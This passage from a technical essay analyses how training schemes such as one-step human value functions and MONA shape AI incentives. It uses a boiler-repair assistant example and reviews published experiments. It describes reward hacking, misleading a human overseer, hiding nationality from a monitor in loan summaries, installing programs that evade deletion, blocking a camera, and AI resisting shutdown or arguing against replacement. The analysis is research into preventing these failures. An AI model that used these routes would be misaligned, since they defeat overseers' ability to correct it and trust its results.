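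Under Q^H, the setup and the nudge differ mainly in how often the technician completes them. The nudge beats the skilled repair only if she follows it more than half the time, while the setup would do so if she bridged the contacts more than 37 percent of the time. An exploit that needs her cooperation twice scores much lower. If she had to follow two misleading instructions, each with probability 0.6, the nudge would score 0.36 × 15 + 0.64 × 1 = 6.04, and the assistant would make the skilled repair instead. The score falls for the same reason as in the five-visit overhaul.

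The last column assumes that the technician carries on. If the firm sends the assistant out alone, the assistant makes the wiring decision itself. Following the instruction scores 15 there and ignoring it scores 1, so the assistant always follows it, and the wanted value falls from −5.6 to −10.

### A test for control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to work out which parts of the world a scoring method gives an agent a reason to influence. It represents the decision problem as a *causal influence diagram*, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. One kind of node stands for the agent's decision, another for the utility it is trained to maximize, and the rest for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision means the agent knows the value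 of the node it comes from when it decides.

An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable X if influencing X is a way to raise its score. (Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive.) Their formal definition compares two quantities for every optimal policy:

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

U is the total utility. U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. If the two differ, the agent's score depends on its effect on X.

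Let X be the technician's wiring. If the assistant chooses the nudge, which is optimal under Q^H, the expected utility of the visit is 9.4. If she instead wired the monitor as she would have after a plain repair, with no misleading instruction on the job sheet, the expected utility would fall to 1. The assistant therefore has a control incentive on her wiring, and 8.4 of the nudge's 9.4 points come from influencing it.

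Everitt and colleagues prove that a control incentive on X is possible if and only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility node. In their example, a system chooses posts for a user and gets a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system has a possible incentive to change the user's opinions. They remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, so changing the user's real opinions no longer affects the reward.

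The path test can show that an incentive is possible or rule it out. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes two further conditions for an incentive to exist: the agent must be able to influence the variable, and doing so must increase its expected reward. Everitt and colleagues also note that a diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is. The setup and the nudge have the same diagram under Q^H and differ only in the 2 percent and 60 percent figures.

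### Diagrams for approval and for Q^H

Farquhar and colleagues apply the path test to MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the task. Each state affects a reward, and all the rewards count toward the score, so the agent has a control incentive on all the later states and rewards.

Under MONA, an action's score depends only on the immediate reward and the approval. The agent has a control incentive on both of these and on the state the action leads to, but not on later states and rewards, because they do not affect the score.

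Neither paper includes the diagram for Q^H, but it follows from the definition. The path test applies to a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues note that one can treat later decisions as ordinary events by fixing a policy for them in advance. For Q^H, that fixed policy is the human's. The AI's action affects the next state, which affects the human's next action, which affects the state after that, and so on to the end of the task. Each state and action affects a recorded reward, and the score is the sum of those rewards.

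An AI trained on Q^H may have control incentives on all the later states, the recorded rewards and the human's later actions. It has none on its own later actions, which do not appear in the diagram, or on anything that affects the rewards only through those actions.

Values fitted to old records have a different diagram. The developers fix the network before the AI acts, so an action's score depends only on the situation and the action, and nothing that happens afterwards can change it. Everitt and colleagues' remedy for the post-choosing system works in the same way. Here are the four cases together:

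| Can the agent raise its score by influencing… | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Q^H from fresh rollouts | Q^H fitted to old records | Approval by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| later states and recorded rewards? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| the human's later actions? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| its own later actions? | Yes | No | No | No |
| the overseer's beliefs when she rates? | Only if her rating is the reward | Only if her rating is the reward | No | Yes |

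A "no" in this table affects the agent's behavior only where the technician's forecasts differ from what happens, as they do here for the skilled repair (3 against 8) and the nudge (4 against 9.4). If the forecasts were always right, approval would equal Q^H, and an agent trained on either would choose the same actions, even though the diagrams would still differ. It is not yet known how far an overseer can let outcomes shape her ratings before MONA's protection fails. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) has begun to study this question in a small simulated world.

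### Exploits the AI would have to finish itself

Under Q^H, the AI gains nothing by starting a plan that only it would complete. It therefore has no reason to take the cover off the monitor, but once the cover is off, it still has a reason to bridge the contacts, because that single action is worth 20.

This matters most for the softened update, which makes low-scoring actions rarer but does not eliminate them. Suppose the nudge is not available, and the technician makes the plain repair on 94 percent of visits, the skilled repair on 5 percent and the setup on 1 percent. At a temperature of 2, the assistant chooses the setup on 0.14 percent of visits. But when the cover is off, it bridges the contacts more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the technician. The full exploit therefore happens on 0.14 percent of visits, up from 0.02 percent, even though the setup is seven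 times rarer.

An assistant can also begin an exploit for an innocent reason. If taking the cover off let the technician clean a fan, raising the value of the visit from 1 to 9, the setup would score 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 9 = 9.22. The greedy assistant would then choose it over the skilled repair, arrive at the exposed contacts and bridge them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this can also happen under MONA, since an agent may find the first part of an exploit by accident and then need to plan only the rest. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such exploits, because the early steps of a long exploit are unlikely to all look worthwhile on their own.

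### Resources and shutdown

Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown help an agent act later, and under Q^H the human does the later acting.

Under Q^H, a resource is worth what the human would achieve with it. If the assistant orders spare seals, the technician will use them, so the order earns credit. Now suppose the assistant could get the administrator password for the monitoring system, but doing so would reduce its reward by 1. An agent that expected to use the password itself might gain 50 by rewriting every boiler's report. The technician would only use it to look up an old fault code occasionally, which is worth 0.5, so getting the password scores −0.5. Q^H does reward the assistant for acquiring money and staff, which are useful to almost anyone, but only up to what the human would achieve with them. That limit is higher for a more capable human.

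The argument about shutdown is similar. Suppose an engineer may switch the assistant off after this visit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the assistant's action can affect whether it is still running, which affects its later actions and their rewards, so it may have an incentive to stay on. Under Q^H, the technician takes the later actions whether or not the assistant is running, so switching it off affects no reward and the incentive disappears.

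This depends on the human being able to carry on. If switching off the assistant also ended the repair visit, the remaining rewards would be lost, and Q^H would favor actions that prevented the switch-off. If the engineer kept the technician waiting for an hour, preventing the interruption would be worth 1. Since the switch does not affect the score, the assistant also has no reason to help the engineer.

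### Agents whose actions someone can override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what agents learn when the action carried out can differ from the one they chose, because a supervisor steps in or a part is damaged. It compares four algorithms on two small grid worlds. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless it first disables a switch. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

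Two of the algorithms were versions of SARSA. "Virtual" SARSA updates its estimates with the next action the agent's own policy would choose, and "empirical" SARSA uses the next action that was carried out. Evolution strategies, the fourth algorithm, tries whole policies and favors those with a high total reward.

| Algorithm | Assumption about later actions | Disables the switch | Drinks the whisky |
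|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action, without interference | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | The policy's choice, without interference | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | The action carried out, with interference | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None; it counts the total reward | Yes | No |

An algorithm that ignores interference leaves the switch alone but also fails to avoid damage to itself. One that takes interference into account avoids the damage but does not leave the switch alone.

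Like empirical SARSA, SARSA on a technician's records uses the actions that were carried out, but these are the technician's actions. The records don't include an engineer switching off the assistant, so an assistant trained on Q^H would leave the switch alone. It would also drink the whisky if the whisky impaired only the assistant. It would have no reason to save its battery or protect its sensors unless the technician needed them too.

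If a supervisor sometimes overruled the technician, the records would include those interventions, and Q^H would be higher for actions that led to situations where the supervisor seldom intervened. Langlois and Everitt's diagram for an agent that acts once before a fixed policy takes over is close to the diagram for Q^H. It allows this kind of incentive, to steer toward situations with less interference, but not an incentive to avoid interference with the current action, for instance by disguising it.

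Their third test involved a supervisor who inspects the agent's policy. The agent first chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. If the agent chooses the real task, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent earns −3. Evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Empirical SARSA stayed in the simulation and exploited the flaw there. Q-learning chose the real task and was caught exploiting the flaw.

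One-step improvement on an honest human would behave as Q-learning did. If the human acts after the first choice, the real task scores 2 and the simulated one 0, so the assistant chooses the real task. In the real task, exploiting the flaw scores 3 and honesty 2. In the simulation, exploiting scores 1 and honesty 0, so the supervisor sees the assistant exploit the flaw and aborts. The assistant gets −3 where the human got 2. The policy improvement theorem doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the environment reacts to what the assistant does, not to what its policy would do elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt think getting caught is arguably the best result, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

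### Relying on the human to repair damage

A supervisor who prevents accidents during training creates another problem. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a self-driving car whose supervisor takes over whenever it is about to leave the road. If the supervisor won't be there later, the car must not learn to rely on these rescues.

By definition, Q^H includes the effect of the human's later corrections. Suppose a quick weld takes half an hour and leaks gas one time in five, while a careful weld takes an hour and a half and never leaks. The technician smells any leak and spends an hour fixing it. Under the firm's original measure, which charged 1 per hour and gave 10 for a boiler still running after a month, the quick weld scores −0.5 − 0.2 + 10 = 9.3 and the careful weld 8.5. An assistant that maximizes Q^H but can't smell gas would choose the quick weld and leave any leak unfixed. If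 every leak means that the boiler is off a month later, the assistant's true return is −0.5 + 0.8 × 10 = 7.5, and the recorded reward omits the danger to the people in the house.

The policy improvement theorem rules this out for an assistant that can detect and fix leaks as well as the technician. The failure comes from a difference in ability, as it did for the learner on the narrow ledge. It can be harmless if the technician stays on the job and the assistant takes only one action, because she will then fix the leak, as assumed in the score.

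### Influencing the person who carries on

The incentive to influence the human remains under Q^H from fresh rollouts because the agent's action affects the reward through what she does. Some of this influence is useful, such as handing the technician the right tool or telling her about a fault, which helps only because it changes what she does next. Other influence misleads her, as the wiring instruction does. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, a frozen model finished the task in the overseer's place, and the agent learned to nudge that model.

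*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a rule that would remove both kinds of influence. An agent using this rule assumes that its current action has no effect on later decisions by other agents or itself, and it relies on a fixed forecast of those decisions. Such an agent would see no benefit in the nudge, because it would expect the technician to wire the monitor the same way whatever the job sheet said. It would choose the skilled repair. But it would also have no reason to ask anyone to open a door, since it would not expect the request to change what they did. The rule also depends on the agent's model of the world marking which things make decisions. If the model represented the technician as a mechanism that makes no decisions, the agent could plan to influence her as it would a pump.

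A narrower approach blocks only one channel of influence. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) score an action only by the effects on reward that do not pass through some "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. They compute the reward as if that part were in the state a default action would have left it in. In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but only if the agent pushes the person into the water. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but an agent trained with the person's position held at "on the path" takes the long way, because pushing no longer improves its score.

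The firm could hold the technician's wiring at what it would have been after a plain repair. The nudge would then score 1, and Q^H would pick the skilled repair. She could still respond to a request for a ladder, and the assistant would still get credit for asking.

This approach still lets the ice cream agent take the short path and collect the 10 if the person has already fallen into the river. The assistant that finds the monitor's cover off does much the same. The blocked scores are also hard to estimate. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure them without further assumptions, so the developers usually need a simulator. An agent with no incentive to change something may still change it as a side effect. In one of the paper's simulations, people's preferences drifted even when a system recommended articles at random.

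### One action that does too much

So far we have assumed that the AI's action ends when the human's turn begins, so an exploit that takes several actions needs the human's help. An action that keeps working by itself removes the need for that help.

Suppose the assistant can install a program on the monitor as a single action. An hour later, when the technician is in charge, the program makes the monitor report a perfect boiler. She finds and deletes it 30 percent of the time, which makes the visit worth 1 instead of 20. Installing the program therefore scores 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 1 = 14.3, higher than any action in the table. If the assistant hid the program better, so that she found it only 10 percent of the time, the score would rise to 18.1.

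The incentives that had disappeared return, but they now apply to the program. The assistant has no reason to keep itself running, but it has a reason to keep the program running, give it access to whatever it needs and stop people from deleting it, because the program continues the plan in the assistant's place. A message that starts other AI agents on a task would have the same effect, as would a payment schedule or a contract that runs for years.

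The same difficulty arises in MONA, and Farquhar and colleagues discuss it in terms of step size. Most tasks have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one web request. They advise keeping steps safely below the smallest size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm, and they warn that this may be a severe restriction for a strongly superhuman system. A firm using Q^H could also require every program the assistant starts to stop when the technician takes over. The program would then never run, and installing it would not make the visit worth more.

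Letting the AI plan several of its own actions before the human takes over also enlarges the step. If the assistant in the example planned two, it could take the cover off and bridge the contacts itself. The setup would then score 20, more than any other option. Farquhar and colleagues say that longer planning usually produces a more capable system with more room for such exploits, although they construct a small example in which looking two steps ahead earns −91 and looking one step ahead earns 91.

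### Records in which the human used AI

The argument about shutdown assumed that the technician works without the assistant. If she had an AI assistant when the firm collected its records, H is the behavior of a person together with an AI, and the continuation includes the AI's later advice.

Suppose the technician follows the assistant's advice 80 percent of the time, and the assistant would advise her to bridge the contacts. The setup then scores 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 1 = 16.2, not 1.38. The score would stay low if the records came from an older assistant that never gave this advice. The danger grows if the firm keeps refitting the values to recent records, because each round brings the continuation closer to the current assistant's behavior. If the technician eventually followed all of its advice, the scores would match those in ordinary reinforcement learning.

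The assistant's incentive to stay switched on also comes back. On a boiler that has lost pressure, the technician earns 4.7 points alone and 7 if she always follows the advice of an assistant that favors the leak test. If the return covers ten such visits, an action that keeps the assistant running is worth 23 points more than one that lets someone switch it off.

To avoid this, a firm can use records that predate the assistant, or have the human finish the rollouts without AI help. Either choice makes the continuation weaker, so plans that people and AI could complete together get less credit.

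### What old records cannot credit

Values fitted to old records offer some protection against the nudge, because in those records no AI gave the technician wiring instructions. The firm's assistant would choose the skilled repair, provided the technician had tried it often enough. Langlois and Everitt's proofs that Q-learning and SARSA converge assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and a fixed set of records cannot meet that condition.

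The protection can fail when a neural network extrapolates. If the technician's colleagues sometimes left instructions on the job sheet, and those visits usually went well, the network may score the assistant's instruction highly because it looks similar. The score may be too high or too low, and the assistant can't learn from the technician's reaction because the score is fixed.

Old records also reflect the technician's influence on other people. Suppose she often told customers that a rattle was normal, and they didn't call back, which saved the firm an hour each time. The fitted values will include the saved hour in the value of the reassurance, whether or not the rattle was harmless. Everitt and colleagues make a related point about their system for choosing posts. If the model that predicts clicks learned from users whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, its predictions would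 include the effect of that shift. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it by itself.

### Goals that the scores do not reward

A control incentive describes which behavior the training rewards, but the trained model may still pursue something else. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that the model won't do it. If developers have given a model a stable character, for example, it may exploit rewards in ways its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

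*Non-myopia stories* lists reasons why a model trained only on short-term rewards might develop long-term goals. One is that a long-term goal can be simpler. For example, "collect as many stamps as possible" is simpler than the same goal with "by midnight" added. Another is Ngo's point that a model scored on long-run consequences benefits from forecasting them. Q^H is a score of this kind, so a model trained on it may learn to care about long-run results in general. It might then pursue them through its own later actions too, although the scores gave no credit for doing so.

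The post also describes how training could lead to deceptive alignment. Suppose a model wants only blue stamps, and its training rewards stamps of every color. If it cares only about the present episode, it passes up other stamps and scores badly. If it cares about the long run, it has a reason to collect every color during training, because this keeps training from changing its goal. That behavior scores better, so training might favor the long-term version of the wrong goal. The same could happen with Q^H, which scores the model's actions and not its reasons for them.

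One-step improvement starts from a model that imitates people, and such a model may copy their long-term goals. Suppose the technician argued against being replaced 3 percent of the time when her manager talked about it, and that this never affected any boiler. An assistant that imitates her may argue against its own replacement 3 percent of the time. Q^H scores arguing and not arguing equally, so the softened update leaves the rate at 3 percent. To lower the rate, the firm would have to penalize the behavior directly or remove those conversations from the records.

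## Experiments with a fixed policy completing the task

In the boiler example, scoring by Q^H gave the assistant no reason to take the cover off the monitor but rewarded the misleading wiring instruction. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments that bear on both predictions. Most compare ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, which trains on approval. In another, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the result was used in place of approval.

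### Three tasks with a flaw in the reward

Each task has a recorded reward with a known flaw that takes at least two steps to exploit fully, and a separate measure of what the designers wanted.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, reads a short programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code. A frozen copy of the model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. The reward for the code is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a penalty for length, and this counts ten times as much as the rating of the tests. The researchers then check the code against better tests that the model never saw. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this instruction affected what the model explored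 in training.

In the second task, the loan decision, the agent summarizes an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. A frozen model reads each summary and deducts up to 1 point for references to nationality. The researchers generated the applications so that the correct decision matches the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one −1. An agent that decides by cash flow averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a higher average requires using nationality.

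The third task takes place on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent normally scores once. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can score with both boxes. The designers want only one box in the hole, and their own measure gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any other.

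| Task | Agent | Runs per method | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, then code | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | Trivial tests, and code that passes only those | Varied tests and mostly working code |
| Loan decisions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | Decisions that depend on nationality | About the best score possible without nationality |
| Camera and boxes | Small neural network trained with PPO | 10 | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box |

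In the two language model tasks, ordinary training differed from MONA only in crediting the first step with the reward for the second.

After 300 to 400 training updates on the programming task, both agents were making fewer obvious mistakes. By about 500, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, every test used a list already in order, so code that returned its input unchanged passed them all. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list, and it did better on the hidden tests despite earning a lower recorded reward. Both agents tried such exploits during training, but MONA did not reward tests for making the code easy to write.

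On the loan applications, the ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, while the monitor's deductions stayed below 0.002 for both agents. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed. The ordinary agent's summaries had therefore conveyed the applicant's nationality without the monitor detecting it. The penalty for mentioning nationality does not seem to have caused this. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before they began training it.

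Ordinary training does not always find the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which two agents could profit by taking turns to win at very low prices. They expected ordinary training to teach this and MONA to prevent it. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, but under both methods they ended up bidding against each other up to their limits. The researchers attribute this to the training setup. Good behavior under MONA in such a task is weak evidence that MONA works, since ordinary training produced it too.

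### A frozen model makes the loan decision

In Farquhar and colleagues' main loan experiment, the score for a summary did not depend on the decision that followed. They then tried a version in which a frozen model finished the episode by deciding on the loan, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. This estimates Q^H from fresh rollouts, with the frozen model in place of the human.

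Having a frozen model make the final decision removes any reason for the agent to coordinate with its future self, because a summary that only the agent could interpret would earn no extra reward. But the agent quickly learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide partly by nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the decisions changed too. Farquhar and colleagues cite this result to support their rule that approval must not depend on outcomes.

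The rewards gave the agent a strong incentive to influence the frozen model's decisions. Suppose the frozen model decides by cash flow when it reads a neutral summary. It then loses 1 on each of the 30 percent of applications where cash flow points the wrong way. If the agent's summaries reversed half of those decisions, the average reward would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Reversing a tenth of them would still add 0.06. The assistant with the wiring instruction had to give up a skilled repair, but this agent gives up nothing by influencing the decision, so even a small influence raises its reward.

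The policy improvement theorem is no help against this, because in this task the forbidden information is what raises the recorded reward.

### An easy exploit, then a coordinated one

If a frozen model will use nationality without any training, perhaps the ordinary agent in the main loan experiment was never coordinating its two steps. To check, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agents' summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash, which made the decisions instead, and measured what share of the agent's reward was lost. A large loss means that the agent's success depends on making the second decision itself.

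For the MONA agent, the share was about half. It wrote neutral summaries and learned to judge them well, which the frozen model had not learned to do. For the ordinary agent, the share was small early in training and rose to about the same level by the end. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the ordinary agent first found an exploit that needed little coordination, because the frozen model's existing habits were enough to complete it. Later the agent found a better exploit by learning to make more use of its own summaries, and the frozen model did worse with them.

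Q^H scores the two exploits differently. Summaries of the early kind score highly when a frozen model finishes the task, and the follow-up experiment rewarded the same kind. The later improvement would score worse, because it lowers the frozen model's reward. Fixing the continuation therefore removes the part of the exploit that the agent must complete itself but leaves the part that the frozen model will complete.

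Farquhar and colleagues call the early exploit "single-step" because it takes only one trained step. MONA is not guaranteed to prevent such exploits, but the MONA agent in the main experiment did not learn this one. Optimizing one step at a time can't be the whole reason, because the follow-up experiment's agent was also optimized that way. Unlike the follow-up, the main experiment left the reward for the loan decision out of the summary's score.

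### A well-behaved policy finishes the task

The grid world also used a fixed policy to score actions. The researchers computed the policy that does best on the designers' own measure. This policy pushes one box into the hole and leaves the camera alone. They then calculated the value of every state if that policy chose every action from there on, and used those values as the approval. The sum of the immediate reward and this approval is the demonstrator's value function, where the demonstrator is a well-behaved program.

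The researchers calculated approval from outcomes instead of using a person's forecast. The agent trained with MONA still learned to push in one box, both when they computed the policy exactly and when they trained a neural network with PPO. Scoring by outcomes is therefore not enough by itself to bring the exploit back.

The agent might have behaved well only because it never happened to try blocking the camera. To check, the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked it. With MONA, the agent unlearned the exploit and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as it needed from scratch. This happened in all three runs.

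The value of blocking the camera depends on the policy that continues the episode. In an example with made-up route lengths, the honest route takes 10 steps and is worth 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, the full exploit takes 25 steps and is worth 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, and blocking the camera counts as a single action. If the well-behaved policy then takes over and leaves the camera blocked, it pushes in one box, and nothing ends the episode before the 50-step limit. It earns 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, which is less than the honest route earns. If the continuation instead finished the exploit with probability p, blocking would score 0.50 + 1.25p, which is more than 0.90 when p is above 32 percent.

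At the extreme, the policy that finishes the task is the best one for the recorded reward, and it blocks the camera and scores twice. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA with approval from such a policy is optimal for the recorded reward, so the agent would block the camera too. The grid, the recorded reward and the one-step update would be the same as before.

### Whether the continuation completes the exploit

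These results fit a simple explanation: an exploit returns under a fixed continuation when the continuation is likely enough to finish it.

| Task | Who finishes it | Does that policy complete the exploit? | What the trained agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | Frozen Gemini model | Yes, without any intention to | Uses nationality |
| Camera and boxes | Policy that pushes in one box | No | Pushes in one box |
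| Camera and boxes | Best policy for the recorded reward | Yes, as its own plan | Blocks the camera (by proof, not experiment) |

This agrees with Farquhar and colleagues' warning that an overseer who finishes the task herself may unknowingly complete a trick. Her honesty protects her only from exploits that require a deliberate act. Scoring with a box behind a blocked camera takes several moves that no one would make when doing the task normally. In the loan task, the frozen model only had to do its job of reading a summary and deciding to complete the exploit.

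The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the loan task and the grid world differ in much besides the continuation. The loan task uses a language model and has two-step episodes, while the grid world uses a small grid where the researchers could calculate every value exactly and has episodes of up to 50 steps. A cleaner test would keep the loan task and change only who decides. For example, a fixed rule could compare income with expenses on the original application and ignore the agent's summary. If the continuation explains why the agent uses nationality in its summaries, the agent should then stop doing so, because it would have no way to influence the decision.

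### Noisy values and longer horizons

Estimates of Q^H from records contain errors, and developers may let an AI plan several of its own actions before the continuation takes over. Farquhar and colleagues varied both the errors and the number of planned actions in the grid world.

They added random noise to the approval values, with a standard deviation of up to 0.9 in some tests, compared with a value of 1 for one box in the hole. They also varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which the agent plans for itself. A horizon of one is MONA, and a horizon as long as the episode is ordinary reinforcement learning.

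With exact values, an agent with a horizon of one did the intended task, and the exploit became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier values, agents with short horizons failed the task more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with large noise, the researchers found a horizon at which the agent usually solved the task without exploiting the flaw. Finding that horizon in practice would be harder, because a developer who doesn't know about an exploit can't tell how many steps it takes.

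The length of the exploit matters because the agent gains from starting it only if its planning horizon reaches the payoff. In another version of the grid, with four translucent boxes, the agent had to block the camera with one, two or three of them. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the exploit appeared. On larger grids, both the intended task and the exploit took more steps, but the overall pattern was the same.

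Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it exploited the flaw less often than an agent with very noisy approval did. This may be because of how the researchers planned over longer horizons. According to their appendix, they added the approval to the reward at every step and then planned over the total. With a horizon longer than one step, the agent adds up several approval values that each already include the future, so it counts the same consequences more than once. A blocked camera also keeps the episode going, so the agent can collect more of these values. Some of the exploiting at longer horizons may therefore come from double counting rather than from planning further ahead.

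The noise in these tests was random and unrelated to the exploit. The tests show that the method tolerates imprecise values, but they don't cover errors that consistently favor a particular kind of action, as the errors of a network trained on a technician's records might.

### An independent reproduction

In March 2026, Heath, an independent researcher, published a repackaged version of the grid world along with new tests of approval that a system has to learn. The main comparison in that work is between ordinary PPO and MONA with exact approval:

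| Measure | Ordinary PPO | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the flaw | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Does the intended task | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Source of the figures | Data released with the original work | Data released with the original work | Heath's own run |

Heath calculated the first two columns from the result files that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they confirm what the original experiment found without repeating its training runs. Heath did rerun the simpler version, in which the computer works out the best policy exactly instead of training a network.

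For the last column, which is new, Heath replaced exact values with two simple classifiers trained on examples of behavior in the grid. One predicts the probability that an action leads to the intended result, and the other the probability that it leads to the exploit. The approval is the first probability minus the second. This is closer to what a firm would have to do, since nobody can compute exact values for a repair visit. It also gives the overseer a classifier that has learned to recognize the exploit, which real overseers often lack.

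No agent with learned approval used the exploit much, but they mostly failed to do anything useful. The best run completed the intended task 11.9 percent of the time and had an average return of −0.363 on the designers' measure. An agent that wandered for all 50 steps without moving a box into the hole would get about −0.5.

Short training is the most likely explanation. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, and the best one lasted 1,536, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most settings had only one run, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to exploit the flaw, and that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behavior. A longer run could produce competent, honest behavior or a blocked camera, and the zero in the table is not evidence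 for either.

Heath did not test approval based on rollouts in which a fixed policy finishes the task, but lists this test as future work. It would be the closest grid-world counterpart to the frozen model in the loan task. Varying how often the fixed policy completes the exploit could also show whether there is a threshold like the 32 percent in the example above.

### A frozen model in place of a person

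None of these experiments had a person finish the task. The frozen model resembles a human continuation in that it does not change as the agent trains, has its own tendencies, and has no information about the agent's goal. The argument about Q^H relies on these features, but the loan result shows that they do not prevent an agent from steering whoever continues the task.

Other features probably made the frozen model easier to steer than a person would be. The agent was a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so if the frozen model was the same one, as it was in the check for coordination, the two interpreted text in the same way at the start of training. The frozen model also responded in the same way throughout training, whereas a loan officer who read hundreds of these summaries might notice that they were slanted, compare them with the applications, or ask a colleague. The frozen model never saw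 the original application and was told to give only a one-word answer.

Rollouts with people are slow and expensive, so an agent could learn from only a small number of them and would have less chance to discover what influences a particular reader. Developers who wanted more rollouts would probably train a model to imitate the reader. The agent would then learn to exploit the imitation, including any errors in it, and some of what worked on the imitation would fail on the reader.

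People can also be easier to influence than a model, because they get tired, trust a source that has been right before, and may have prejudices of their own. A loan officer who already disliked applicants of one nationality might respond to hints that a model would ignore. The experiment shows that a continuation can complete an exploit unknowingly, but we can infer little from the size of the effect about how large it would be with a person.

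For exploits that require a deliberate act, a frozen language model may be a worse substitute for the learner than a careful person. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in small grid worlds and reports that leading models, without any training on the tasks, earn high recorded rewards while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives. If such a model finished the rollouts, it might bridge the contacts far more often than the technician's 2 percent, and the setup would then get a high score. The paper also suggests that better credit assignment alone may not solve the problem, because capable models settle early on whatever strategy earns reward. In the camera grid, changing the credit assignment was enough to remove an exploit the agent had already learned. But the approval there came from a policy that never blocked the camera, and a language model that pursues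 high scores would not give the same approval.

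## Grading reasoning steps by rollouts or by human judgement

Developers who train language models on mathematics want to know which steps of a long solution are good. They often have a frozen model continue another model's solution from each step several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. They can also ask people whether each step is sound. The first score is a value function, like Q^H, and the second is close to approval. Researchers have compared the two on thousands of solutions, in one case by training the same network on each type of score.

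### Two labels for the same step

A *process reward model* is a network that scores every step of a solution, whereas an *outcome reward model* is usually trained only on whether the final answer is right. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions or to reward a model during training. They need many labeled steps to build a process reward model.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) produced such labels without human raters. A model called the completer finishes the solution several times from the step in question. The *soft label* is the share of these rollouts that end in the right answer. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one of them does, and 0 otherwise. In the boiler example's terms, the state is the problem with the steps written so far, the action is the next step, and the recorded reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The soft label is then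 a Monte Carlo estimate of Q^H, with the completer in the human's place.

Human labelers rate the step itself. PRM800K, a widely used collection that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, contains about 800,000 ratings of model-written steps. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), the Lightman group's system trained on step ratings solved 78 percent of the test questions from a set of competition problems, substantially more than a system trained on final answers.

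Consider the problem of adding the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The prime factors are 3, 7, 13 and 37, so the answer is 40. One solution divides by 3 and 7 and then claims that the remaining 481 is prime, which is false because 481 = 13 × 37. Suppose the completer corrects the mistake in 7 of 8 rollouts. Another solution begins by writing 10101 as 101² − 10², which is true and leads straight to 91 × 111. But suppose the completer usually fails to use this and gets the right answer in only 2 of 8 rollouts.

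| Step | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
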